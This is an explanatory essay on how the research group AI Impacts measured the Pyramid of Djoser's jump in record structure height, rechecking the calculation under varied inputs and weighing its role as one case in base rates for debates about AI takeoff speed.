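# The Pyramid of Djoser as a discontinuity in the trend of structure heights

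## How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in technology

Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser around 2650 BC. It was 62.5 m tall, while the tallest earlier structure on record was about 13 m. The research group AI Impacts measured this increase as thousands of years of progress at once, and in 2020 it listed the pyramid among ten large, clear jumps in the history of technology.

AI Impacts is a project about the future of artificial intelligence. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, and it works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Its questions include how rapidly AI will develop near human level and how much notice people should expect of disruptive change. These questions bear on AI takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it or transforms the world. Researchers disagree about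 how fast and abrupt takeoff will be. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the page where AI Impacts gathers its historical cases, advanced AI that came in a large jump would arguably be more likely to shift power, arrive sooner than predicted and be dangerous.

Some observers expected such a jump for reasons particular to AI. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, named several: software seems open to sudden insights, a new algorithm needs no factories, the ingredients of intelligence may be simple, and AI could speed up its own development. The frequency of jumps in other technologies could serve as a base rate, which evidence specific to AI could then move up or down. Grace also thought that knowing whether to expect a jump would help forecasters decide what to watch. Extrapolating from the pace of automation, or from how quickly AI systems improve,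 makes sense if existing processes carry AI gradually to human level, but is much less informative if progress is abrupt.

### From the bounty to the 2020 results

In January 2015, Grace's list included two really big jumps. Nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosive power by weight, and high-temperature superconductors about 150 years of progress in the temperature at which a material can carry current without resistance.

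To find more examples, AI Impacts (2015) offered the public $50 to $500 in August 2015 for each good example of abrupt technological progress, and guessed that a case as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500. An entry needed only a paragraph, with sources, claiming that some development had caused abrupt progress on some metric. The ideal entry showed more than 20 times the normal annual progress, within less than a year, in a broad category of things. In *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, published in Discover magazine, Hsu reported that the researchers already used thresholds of ten and a hundred years of progress, and that part of their funding came from Elon Musk.

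The bounty closed in November 2016, but the work continued for years, with changing contributors and somewhat varying methods. In 2019 the group tried to make the methods consistent across all its cases and published the procedure on a separate page (AI Impacts, 2019). The main results followed in April 2020, with Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as primary authors. By then the group had examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, where a trend is the series of record values of one metric over time.

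### Suggestions, metrics and records

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists their sources as questions posted on Facebook and Quora, personal communications, the bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs with abrupt steps. Some suggestions were technologies and others were trends, so one person might suggest the Burj Khalifa and another building heights. AI Impacts left around fifty suggested trends unexamined or unfinished.

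To test a suggested jump, the researchers first had to choose what to measure. The cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, might have caused a jump in pounds ginned per worker per day, in the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or in the number of injuries among the workers. The researchers chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They left out quantities that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from a particular grocery store around when her household discovered that it had the cheapest seltzer. They also left out close variants of a metric already known to contain a jump, since anyone can define as many of those as they like. For the same reason, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, preferred to count events rather than jumps, because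 one event, such as a pyramid or a flight, can produce jumps in several overlapping trends.

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, without a formal procedure for selecting cases. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise. It describes the resulting collection as probably skewed heavily towards large jumps, so the share of these trends that contain a large jump is, at best, a loose upper bound on the share among similar technological trends.

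For each metric, the researchers then gathered historical records, sometimes from an existing dataset and otherwise from whatever they could find online. They searched hardest around apparent jumps, since a record missing just before one could make gradual progress look sudden, whereas gaps in a long flat stretch would change little. When a figure was uncertain, they entered the highest value they were confident had been reached. For example, if something measured between 10 and 12 units in 1909, they entered 10. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015.

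The rule about uncertain values is cautious for the uncertain record, because a low figure makes the step up to that record smaller, but it makes the step to the next record bigger. AI Impacts knew this, and would note the higher figure if it seemed likely and affected the following point.

### Choosing the previous trend

AI Impacts measured each jump relative to what one would expect from the earlier trend. For every record after the first few, the researchers reassessed the trend up to that point, because the best guess can change as more data accumulates. For example, if a series stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a record from 1992 with the linear climb since 1967 rather than with an exponential curve starting in 1900.

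By default, AI Impacts treated a trend as either linear, adding the same amount every year, or exponential, multiplying by the same factor every year. They tended to call a series linear if it did not curve upwards, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They did not generally search for a better-fitting curve.

The choice between an exponential and a linear trend can greatly change the estimated size of a jump. By Grace's figures, the effectiveness of explosives by weight doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. At the earlier pace, eleven doublings would take about 6,000 years, which is where her early estimate came from. On a scale where TNT is 1, effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years and then went to about 4,500. On a linear trend, that last increase would take about three million years.

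Explosives count as a huge jump on either reading, but other cases are less certain. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the group compared it with British warships, whose size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

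After choosing the trend's shape and starting date, the researchers calculated the yearly rate from the first and last records in the period, without fitting a line to the records between them. They considered this simpler rate a reasonable proxy because they had already picked a period over which the trend held. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives an example with bridges. The longest suspension span grew from 176 m in 1826 to 564 m in 1929, which is 388 m in 103 years, or about 3.8 m a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 m, over 130 years of progress at that rate. The method is easy to check, but it depends heavily on the oldest record in the period, which for ancient technologies is often the one we know least about.

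A sudden advance may also be the start of a period of faster growth. After one jump, AI Impacts generally still measured the next advance against the old trend, and it started a new trend only after two jumps in a row. Two consecutive jumps in its tables can therefore reflect a single change in growth rate. In the tallest-building record in *Historic trends in structure heights*, for example, the Singer Building of 1908 is 383 years ahead of the slow earlier trend. The Metropolitan Life Tower, a year later, is another 320 years ahead because AI Impacts was still using that trend. By 1931 it was using the new, much steeper trend, so the Empire State Building was only 10 years ahead, though it was far taller than either.

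### Counting the years

The rest is arithmetic. For a linear trend:

- years of progress = (new record − last record) ÷ yearly rate
- size of the jump = years of progress − years since the last record

For an exponential trend the same sum uses the logarithms of the records, so that every doubling counts equally.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that was at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800 because of a new development. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. Since it took only five, the development is 95 years ahead of the trend.

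AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning abrupt progress far above what extrapolating the past trend would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate and one of at least 100 years is large, so the 95-year example is moderate.

Because the method subtracts expected progress, it finds no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the progress that people would have expected in that century, however sudden the final step looked. The method also excludes jumps from zero. The first scooter of a given model raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such beginnings as a separate phenomenon.

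AI Impacts used some records only to establish a trend and did not test them as possible discontinuities. The researchers usually excluded a point from testing if it had fewer than two earlier points to form a trend, if its value was too ambiguous, or if they suspected that earlier records were missing. They made exceptions when they could reason around a gap. For instance, no full series for the world's largest ships was available, but the largest ship overall could never have been smaller than the largest British warship, and the two were almost the same size shortly before the *Great Eastern*. The overall trend therefore could not have been much steeper than the naval one. The researchers also measured very old jumps in structure height, although they presumed their early records were incomplete, reasoning that such large jumps were unlikely to depend much on exactly which earlier structures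 they had found.

### From "large" to "robust"

Anyone who chooses the same records, trend shape and period will calculate the same size for a discontinuity. But the formula gives an exact-looking number even when the trend is poorly supported. If the earlier records are few, or scatter widely around any curve fitted to them, it isn't surprising when the next record misses the curve.

So a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend. Those that passed are called robust discontinuities. Grace made these judgements for the 2020 results without a numerical test. She asked whether the new point lay clearly outside the plausible continuations of the old trend, so a more ambiguous trend needed a bigger jump. European book production shows why this step was needed. By the formula, it has four large discontinuities, the last two after the invention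 of the printing press. Grace accepted none as robust, because a somewhat noisy series with points up to a century apart will sometimes be a century ahead of its trend.

Korzekwa explains that the team mostly set out to describe what had happened, and only secondarily to reconstruct what a forecaster would have predicted, so calling a discontinuity "robust" does not mean that people at the time would have been surprised. For example, when aircraft first crossed the Atlantic, steamship times could have seemed to be improving exponentially, and only later voyages showed that the improvement was linear. Taking those later voyages into account makes the first flight a bigger jump than it would have been to a forecaster at the time. Korzekwa also thought it likely that nobody in the past had all the information on building heights that the team had collected, because progress took place in different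 parts of the world. He preferred description partly because it doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have expected.

Grace called much of the data at least somewhat unreliable and expected further work to correct many details. She would not have been surprised if the list of robust events changed by one or two entries, but would have been if it gained or lost more than three.

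Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the *Great Eastern* (1858), the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), the Paris Gun (a German long-range gun of the First World War, 1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987). The pyramid is about 4,500 years older than the other nine, which all fall within 130 years of one another.

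## Calculating the size of the Djoser jump

AI Impacts took its heights from numerous Wikipedia lists of tall buildings and structures. It made small adjustments where the lists disagreed and filled some gaps from elsewhere online, but it did not extensively verify the figures. From this collection it made four series of records:

- the tallest structures ever built on land
- the tallest freestanding structures ever built, which leaves out masts that need guy wires
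- the tallest freestanding structures standing at each date
- the tallest buildings ever built

The three structure series measure height to the tip, including any antenna. The buildings series uses architectural height, which includes spires but not antennas or flagpoles.

The Pyramid of Djoser is in all three structure series but not in the buildings series, which starts in 1221 and covers only places where people regularly live or work. The structure series share the same early records, because guyed masts did not take the overall record until 1954 and the list of standing structures matches the all-time list until after 1311. Djoser's jump is therefore the same size in all three, but this agreement doesn't make the result more certain, because the calculation uses the same records each time.

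Only three records come before the pyramid. The oldest is 5 m in 10,000 BC, which roughly matches Göbekli Tepe, a site in Turkey that may be one of the earliest temples. The Tower of Jericho reached 8.5 m around 8000 BC. The Anu ziggurat, a raised temple platform in the city of Uruk in present-day Iraq, reached 13 m around 4000 BC.

### From 13 m to 62.5 m

AI Impacts treated the early part of the series as exponential. The growth rate and the years of progress therefore come from natural logarithms, written "ln":

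- yearly growth = ln(last record ÷ first record) ÷ years between them
- years of progress = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ yearly growth

The first record is 5 m in 10,000 BC, the last is 13 m in 4000 BC, and the new one is Djoser's 62.5 m in 2650 BC. The Tower of Jericho drops out, because the growth rate depends only on the two ends of the trend. This gives:

- yearly growth = ln(13 ÷ 5) ÷ 6,000 = 0.00015925, or about 0.0159% a year
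- years of progress = ln(62.5 ÷ 13) ÷ 0.00015925 = about 9,860 years
- size of the jump = 9,860 − 1,350 = 8,510 years

AI Impacts rounds this to "~9000" in its table of height discontinuities.

At the same growth rate, the record in 2650 BC would have been about 16 m, so the pyramid was nearly four times as tall as expected. The record would not have reached the pyramid's height of 62.5 m until about AD 5860. AI Impacts did not publish either of these extrapolations.

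In her 2020 post, Grace writes that the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 m, whereas the calculation uses six thousand. She may have had in mind the whole period from the first record to the pyramid, which is 7,350 years. If the rise to 13 m really had taken 7,000 years, growth would have been slower and the jump bigger, at about 10,150 years. (This is again not an AI Impacts figure.)

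### Why a fivefold rise counts for so many years

Djoser was 4.8 times as tall as the previous record, an increase of about 2.27 doublings. This equals thousands of years of progress at the previous rate because height had been growing so slowly. AI Impacts did not publish a doubling time, but growth of 0.0159% a year implies one of about 4,350 years, so 2.27 doublings would take about 9,860 years. If the record had been doubling every 20 years, the same increase would have been only about 45 years of progress, too little for a large discontinuity.

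AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years, smaller than Djoser's, although the weapons beat the previous record more than 2,000-fold. So a jump's size in years depends as much on how slow earlier progress was as on how far the new record beat the old one.

The figure also depends on whether the trend is treated as exponential or linear. AI Impacts published no linear version, but the same records are enough to calculate one. The record height rose by 8 m between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, or about 1.3 mm a year. Djoser added 49.5 m, which would take 37,125 years at that rate. Subtracting the 1,350 years that had passed since 4000 BC leaves about 35,800 years, more than four times the exponential result.

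The two results differ so much because exponential growth adds more height each year as the record rises. Growth of 0.0159% a year adds about 2 mm a year to a 13 m record and about 1 cm a year to a 62.5 m record. Linear growth adds 1.3 mm a year at any height.

The exponential is the more cautious choice here because it gives the smaller jump, though it is not clearly the better fit. The record rose by 3.5 m in the 2,000 years between the oldest structure and the Tower of Jericho, and then by 4.5 m in the next 4,000 years, so growth slowed even in metres per year. These three records look linear by AI Impacts' usual rule of thumb because they do not curve upwards, but three points are very weak evidence about the shape of a curve.

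### The Meidum Pyramid

The next record came only 40 years later, around 2610 BC, when the Meidum Pyramid reached 91.65 m. AI Impacts kept the exponential trend that starts in 10,000 BC, but the trend now ended with Djoser:

- yearly growth = ln(62.5 ÷ 5) ÷ 7,350 = about 0.0344% a year
- years of progress = ln(91.65 ÷ 62.5) ÷ 0.000344 = about 1,114 years
- size of the jump = 1,114 − 40 = 1,074 years

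Meidum's jump is much smaller than Djoser's, partly because the increase in height was smaller and partly because including Djoser more than doubled the growth rate.

A jump of 1,074 years is still more than ten times the threshold for a large discontinuity, but Grace did not judge it robust because she found it fairly unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser. Treating Djoser as a one-off and keeping the old growth rate would put Meidum about 2,360 years ahead, while assuming that growth had sped up permanently and using only the rate between the ziggurat and Djoser would put it about 290 years ahead. AI Impacts published neither of these figures. Both are above the 100-year threshold, but they differ by a factor of eight, and the earlier records don't help to choose between them. A forecaster who thought that growth had sped up even more than the second estimate assumes could have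 expected something like Meidum.

Grace thought that the more basic change was in the growth rate, and that Djoser's jump was just the start of it. Over about a hundred years, Egyptians built five pyramids that each broke the height record, and the last reached 146.5 m.

The third of these, the Bent Pyramid, shows how much a new trend changes the result. It was about 13 m taller than Meidum. On the old exponential trend, it would be more than 300 years ahead, by a calculation that AI Impacts did not publish. But after two jumps in a row, AI Impacts had switched to a much steeper trend, which put the Bent Pyramid only 12 years ahead. AI Impacts ignored those 12 years because its sources differed by about five years on when the pyramid set the record. Dating errors matter much less for Djoser, since dating that pyramid a century later would shorten its 8,510-year jump by only 100 years.

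### The Eiffel Tower

After the pyramids, the height record hardly rose for nearly four thousand years. Lincoln Cathedral, at 160 m, passed the tallest pyramid in 1311, and the Washington Monument reached 169.3 m in 1884. The Eiffel Tower then reached 300 m in 1889.

In the all-time series, AI Impacts compared the Eiffel Tower with a straight line from 5 m in 10,000 BC to the Washington Monument's 169.3 m in 1884. That line rises about 1.4 cm a year, so the tower's extra 130.7 m represents about 9,450 years of progress after subtracting the five years between the two structures. AI Impacts rounds this to "~10,000", which makes the tower look like a bigger jump than the pyramid.

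However, AI Impacts used an exponential trend for the pyramid and a linear one for the tower. Using the same kind of trend for both reverses the order:

| Structure | Exponential trend | Linear trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 8,510 years | about 35,800 years |
| Eiffel Tower (all-time series) | about 1,930 years | 9,450 years |

Only the exponential-trend figure for Djoser and the linear-trend figure for the tower come from AI Impacts. The pyramid's jump is roughly four times the tower's whether the trend is linear or exponential.

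The tower's jump shrinks to 54 years in the series of structures still standing. Lincoln Cathedral lost its spire in 1548, and the tallest standing structure in the 1700s was shorter than the Great Pyramid had originally been. The record then recovered quickly, from 147.3 m in 1874 to 169.3 m in 1884, or 2.2 m a year. At that rate, the tower's extra 130.7 m would have taken about 59 years, 54 more than the five that had passed.

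The tower is 9,450 years ahead of the trend if the trend starts in 10,000 BC, but 54 years ahead if it starts in 1874, even though its height and predecessor are the same in both calculations. Grace accepted the 54-year jump as robust but not the 9,450-year one, because the all-time record had shown little ongoing progress for the tower to depart from.

In the standing series, Rouen Cathedral beat the previous record by only 3.7 m in 1876, but AI Impacts puts it 307 years ahead of trend, almost six times as far as the Eiffel Tower. This is because AI Impacts compared Rouen with the slow trend from 10,000 BC and the tower with the fast recent trend. Djoser doesn't present this choice of trends, because the three earlier records show no recent burst of growth.

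### How far the inputs would have to change

The data are uncertain, so it helps to repeat the calculation with different inputs. *Saqqara*, a guide to the site from the Institute of Egyptian Art and Archaeology at the University of Memphis in Tennessee, gives the pyramid's height as about 60 m. The date and height of the oldest record, Göbekli Tepe, are also uncertain. It is often dated to around 9500 BC, and estimates of its height run from 5 to 6 m.

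The ziggurat matters most to this calculation. Grace was confused by its height of 13 m because she understood it to be a flat structure with a temple on top that looks about as tall as the structure itself. She did not think this affected whether Djoser was a big discontinuity. If the temple doubled the height, the record in 4000 BC would have been about 26 m.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the exponential trend. Only the first row is AI Impacts' own result.

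| Input | Size of Djoser's jump |
| --- | --- |
| AI Impacts' inputs | 8,510 years |
| Pyramid 60 m tall instead of 62.5 m | about 8,250 years |
| First record in 9500 BC instead of 10,000 BC | about 7,690 years |
| First record 6 m instead of 5 m | about 10,840 years |
| Record of 4000 BC 26 m instead of 13 m | about 1,840 years |

Doubling the ziggurat's height removes more than three quarters of the jump. A taller ziggurat leaves less height for the pyramid to add, and it also makes the earlier trend steeper, so each extra metre represents fewer years.

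The jump would still be large, though. For Djoser to be less than 100 years ahead of the trend, the 4000 BC record would have to be about 38 m, nearly three times the height in the data. AI Impacts did not publish this threshold either. With a 38 m record, growth since 10,000 BC would have been about 0.034% a year, and reaching 62.5 m would have taken roughly 1,450 years, about a century longer than the 1,350 years that had passed. If the record were a little over 39 m, the pyramid would not be ahead of the trend at all.

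The break-even height also depends on the date of the missing record. A structure from 3000 BC would have to be about 54 m tall to reduce the jump to 100 years, because it would predate Djoser by only 350 years, leaving much less expected progress to subtract.

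## Judging whether the jump is robust

Djoser's jump seems robust mainly because only a very large error in the records would bring it below 100 years. The heights and dates are uncertain, but they probably don't contain an error that large.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes "large and robust" cases as those that are "particularly large and not highly sensitive to methodology". Djoser's jump fits that description well. AI Impacts' own definition differs in requiring a clear departure from an established trend. There were three records in the 6,000 years before Djoser, and the last was already 1,350 years old, so there was hardly an established trend to depart from.

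### Grace's judgement

In a summary spreadsheet of her judgements, Grace marked Djoser as a clear divergence from the trend. Another column is for whether each case looks intuitively like a "clear impressive jump relative to a going trend". The entry for Djoser is "no", with the reason "old, sparse". The other nine events on the list of large robust discontinuities all have a "yes" in that column.

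The record Djoser beat was also unusually old. For the other nine events, the previous record was at most 12 years old.

The two entries for Djoser can both be right. Someone could think that there was barely a trend before the pyramid and that no sensible continuation of that trend would have reached 62.5 m by 2650 BC. The spreadsheet has a similar comment on the first intercontinental ballistic missile, that there was no clear trend before it but it was very big compared to any plausible trend. This is consistent with Grace's rule that a more ambiguous trend needs a bigger jump.

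### The Chakzam Bridge

Grace did not always judge a very large jump in a sparse record to be robust. The Chakzam Bridge, a suspension bridge in Tibet, opened in 1430 with a span of 137 m, when the longest earlier span on record was 72 m. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*, this is a discontinuity of 2,230 years. The researchers informally tried other straight-line trends, and Chakzam was a discontinuity with all of them, but Grace still did not judge it robust.

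| | Pyramid of Djoser | Chakzam Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the jump | 8,510 years | 2,230 years |
| Number of earlier records | 3 | 4 |
| Age of the last record | 1,350 years | 53 years |
| New record ÷ last record | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Looks like a clear jump from a going trend | "no" | "sort of" |
| Judged robust | yes | no |

The spreadsheet's reasons for doubting Chakzam are that the data are sparse and very old, and that it is unclear whether the researchers know what else existed. These reasons apply at least as much to the Pyramid of Djoser, which is 4,000 years older and has fewer records before it. If these were the only considerations, Grace did not treat the two alike.

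The best defence of the difference is that Djoser's jump would survive a larger error in the previous record. Chakzam's jump would fall below 100 years if the previous record had been about 1.8 times as long as the one in the data, whereas Djoser's would do so only if the previous record had been 2.9 times as tall. AI Impacts published neither factor. It is also easier to lose track of an old bridge than of a stone monument, although a tall tower of timber or mud brick could disappear too.

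But a large margin was not always enough. In 1943, flashes of light from argon beat the previous record for light intensity about 45-fold, which put them 995 years ahead of an exponential trend with four earlier points. Grace judged that jump not robust either, and the reason listed in the spreadsheet is "short or sparse trend". So the Pyramid of Djoser seems to have been judged somewhat leniently. I think it got its label because of the size of the jump rather than the quality of the trend.

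### Other tall structures before Djoser

The early heights can be compared with other accounts, starting with those of the ziggurat at Uruk. According to Artefacts Berlin's *About the project*, a page on digital reconstructions of the city, builders raised the ziggurat's terrace at least ten times until it was about 12 m high, and the White Temple stood on top. Smarthistory's *White Temple and ziggurat, Uruk* dates the temple and ziggurat together to about 3517–3358 BC.

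13 m is about right for the terrace alone, and Grace had reason to suspect that the temple made the structure taller. Some accounts give 21 m. But 4000 BC is probably about 500 years too early for the finished monument. Correcting the date makes Djoser's jump bigger, because the earlier growth becomes slower and there are fewer years of expected progress to subtract.

AI Impacts' series also leaves out the Grand Menhir Brisé, a stone that stood in Brittany from around 4700 BC and now lies in four pieces. It is about 20 m long, though its base must have been underground. It was taller than the ziggurat's terrace, but it belongs in the series only if a single stone counts as a structure.

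The Tower of Jericho, at 8.5 m, affects the result only if the trend starts there, for example because someone distrusts the figures for Göbekli Tepe. The table shows how each change affects the jump, still using an exponential trend. Only the first figure comes from AI Impacts.

| Earlier records | Size of Djoser's jump |
| --- | --- |
| AI Impacts' records | 8,510 years |
| Trend starts with the Tower of Jericho in 8000 BC | about 13,430 years |
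| Ziggurat 13 m tall, in 3500 BC | about 9,830 years |
| Ziggurat and temple 21 m tall, in 3500 BC | about 4,090 years |
| Ziggurat and temple 26 m tall, in 3500 BC | about 2,610 years |
| Grand Menhir Brisé, 20 m tall, as the last record | about 2,310 years |

The lowest figure is still the one for a 26 m ziggurat in 4000 BC, about 1,840 years.

No known earlier Egyptian building was tall enough to change the calculation. Egyptians of high rank had mastabas, flat-topped rectangular tombs of mud brick. The highest was 6 m, according to *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* (Mark, 2016). Even the wall around Djoser's complex was only about 10.5 m high.

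Landreau, Piton and colleagues (2024) report in *On the possible use of hydraulic force* that the Gisr el-Mudir, a huge stone enclosure a few hundred metres west of the pyramid, probably predates it and that the enclosure's walls contain about a third of the pyramid's volume. The masonry faces of its western wall are only about 3.2 m high, far short of a height record. But if the dating is right, Egyptians were already building on a large scale in stone before the pyramid, and the jump in the volume of stone structures might be much smaller than the jump in height.

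### What two missing buildings would do

All these corrections change one old record, and the earlier trend remains slow. The result would be very different if builders had already started building taller structures shortly before Djoser.

Suppose someone built a 30 m structure in 2750 BC and a 45 m one in 2700 BC. The first would be about 4,000 years ahead of the old trend and the second about 1,590. After two jumps in a row, AI Impacts would start a new trend, with growth of about 0.8% a year. At that rate, heights would grow from 45 m to 62.5 m in about 41 years. Djoser's pyramid came 50 years after the 45 m structure, so it would be slightly behind the new trend.

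One missing building would not have this effect. With only the 45 m structure added, AI Impacts would keep the old trend, and Djoser would still be about 1,040 years ahead of it.

If the two imaginary buildings had existed, Djoser would no longer be a discontinuity, but the 30 m building would itself be a huge jump. Removing all large jumps would require a longer series of lost buildings, each only a little taller than expected. The claim that heights jumped at some point in the early third millennium BC is therefore safer than the claim that the jump happened with Djoser.

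There is no sign of earlier tall buildings in Egypt, and the way the pyramid was built suggests that its builders had none to copy.

### How the pyramid went up

Imhotep, the king's vizier, seems to have started with a mastaba. Mark describes many stages and some false starts. The first mastaba was square, which was unusual, and the builders made it in two stages before changing it to a rectangle. They went through several more plans and ended with six mastaba-like levels, each smaller than the one below. Mark still thinks Imhotep probably had a square-based pyramid in mind from the beginning.

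The builders used limestone blocks shaped like large clay bricks and laid them in courses that leaned inward, which made the pyramid more stable. The local rock lies in beds 30 to 60 cm thick, which workers could cut into blocks fairly easily. According to Landreau and colleagues, the pyramid contains more than 2.3 million blocks with an average weight of 300 kg.

It is uncertain how the builders lifted the blocks. Ramps are a common suggestion. Landreau and colleagues propose a float in a water-filled shaft, but they have not found the link that would have supplied the shaft's water, and some Egyptologists have been sceptical.

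### New technique or royal demand?

The new technique clearly mattered. Earlier kings also wanted impressive tombs, but stacking levels of stone with inward-leaning courses let Imhotep build about ten times as high as the tallest mastaba. Mark calls Djoser the first king to build in stone. The Gisr el-Mudir may contradict this, but it is a low enclosure, so the stacked design would still be new.

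Building with 690,000 tonnes of stone took a large supply of labour as well as technique. Ghosh's *These are the world's tallest structures throughout history* gives an estimate of 11,000 working days for the Tower of Jericho, which a small community could manage over some decades. Djoser's pyramid needed a king who could command far more labour, and Mark describes Djoser as an ambitious builder. Nobody knows why Imhotep decided to build higher than a mastaba.

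Later history suggests that demand and resources were at least as important as technique. Egyptians still knew how to stack stone after the Great Pyramid, but their later pyramids tended to be smaller. A taller pyramid also took far more resources to build, because it needed a wider base. The Great Pyramid is 2.3 times as tall as Djoser's and, by these sources' estimates, nearly nine times as heavy.

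Grace raised a similar possibility about the Paris Gun, that Germany could have built such a gun earlier but nobody had thought it worthwhile. If that was also true of tall structures, the jump in 2650 BC reflects a change in what a king wanted and had the resources to build, as well as in what builders could do. We can't cleanly separate the two with the evidence we have.

### The later pyramids and the long plateau

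The five record pyramids were not independent events. Ghosh credits a single king, Sneferu, with the vision behind Meidum, the Bent Pyramid and the Red Pyramid. Sneferu's son Khufu built the Great Pyramid, which raised the record to 146.5 m around 2570 BC.

Progress was also uneven. The Meidum Pyramid partly collapsed at some point, and the builders of the Bent Pyramid reduced its slope partway up, apparently to keep it from failing.

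From Djoser to the Great Pyramid, the record grew by about 1.06% a year, nearly 70 times as fast as before Djoser. Extrapolating that rate would have predicted a structure of about 425 m by 2470 BC, but nothing taller than the Great Pyramid was built until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. In Ghosh's timeline, Old St Paul's Cathedral in London takes the record in 1221, but the height of its spire is disputed, and 90 years make little difference to a plateau this long.

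Grace saw the change in growth rate as more basic than the jump, and the later pyramids partly support this view. But Djoser accounts for 2.3 of the 3.5 doublings in height between the ziggurat and the Great Pyramid. At the later pyramids' pace, the record would have taken about 150 years to rise from 13 m to 62.5 m. If Djoser had been part of that fast growth, heights would have started rising around 2800 BC and passed through 20, 30 and 50 m, but no known building fills that gap. On present evidence, the record jumped first and then grew quickly for about 80 years.

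## Using the jump as a base rate for AI takeoff

The Pyramid of Djoser appears in the debate about AI takeoff as one of ten events on a list. None of the writers discussed here bases a prediction about AI on the pyramid alone. A single case shows that large jumps can happen, which hardly anyone disputes given the example of nuclear weapons. People disagree about how often such jumps happen, and the pyramid is relevant to that question only as one of the events counted.

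### What the rates measure

AI Impacts gives the frequency of large robust discontinuities in several ways:

| Rate | All trends | Trends with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trends with a large robust discontinuity | 12 of 38 (32%) | – |
| Large robust discontinuities per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| New data points that were one | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Total progress that came from them | 14% | 38% |

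The 32% is the share of trends that had such a jump at any point in the period AI Impacts examined. That period was about 12,000 years for structure heights and two years for an image-recognition contest, so some trends had a much better chance of showing a jump than others.

The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for 3 of the 12 trends with a jump, because AI Impacts kept three series of structure heights with the same early records. Without the pyramid, the share of trends with a jump would be 9 of 38, or 24%. Keeping the pyramid but counting the three series as one gives 10 of 36, or 28%. Counting whole areas of technology gives 9 of 21, or 43%, since a broad area has more chances to contain a jump. AI Impacts published none of these alternatives, and I don't see a strong reason to prefer one of them.

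The pyramid hardly affects the average yearly rate of jumps across trends. One jump in 12,000 years is about 0.008% a year, so the three height series together contribute about 1% of the average. AI Impacts also pooled the years of all its metrics and got a rate of about 0.02% a year, a fifth of the average across trends. Long ancient series with few records lower the pooled rate, so including the series that contain Djoser makes jumps look rarer by this measure.

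The Pyramid of Djoser's share of progress in structure height depends on whether we measure progress in metres or doublings. The height record has risen from 5 m to about 830 m, the height of the Burj Khalifa. The pyramid raised the record by 49.5 m, which is 6% of the total rise in metres but 31% in doublings.

### Rare or common?

In 2018, before finishing most of this work, AI Impacts called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". It had by then verified around five jumps of more than ten years. It also reviewed arguments that AI would be an exception, such as the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and found none convincing.

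Grace wrote in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. But the team later received better suggestions and found many jumps where it wasn't looking for them. The more systematic method also picked up jumps that look unremarkable on a graph, and Grace was less sure that those mattered.

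Two years later, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cited Grace's examples in support of gradual progress. The findings are consistent with this reading. Although the trends were chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, 26 of the 38 had no large robust jump, and about 86% of progress happened outside such jumps.

### A less selective sample

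The 32% is a loose upper bound for similar trends because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, though it may have missed jumps in trends that it examined only for short periods.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. By his judgement, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. AI Impacts' share without Djoser is also 24%, but the match is a coincidence, because "big" was a looser standard than "large and robust". Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test, leaving 4 of 50, which he rounded to about 10%.

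AI Impacts' earlier work provides a small check on that guess. It had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and had found large robust discontinuities in three. If the same share held for all 12, about 5 of the 50 technologies would qualify, which is again about 10%. But seven is a small sample, and Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. His list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms, and AI is a very broad field.

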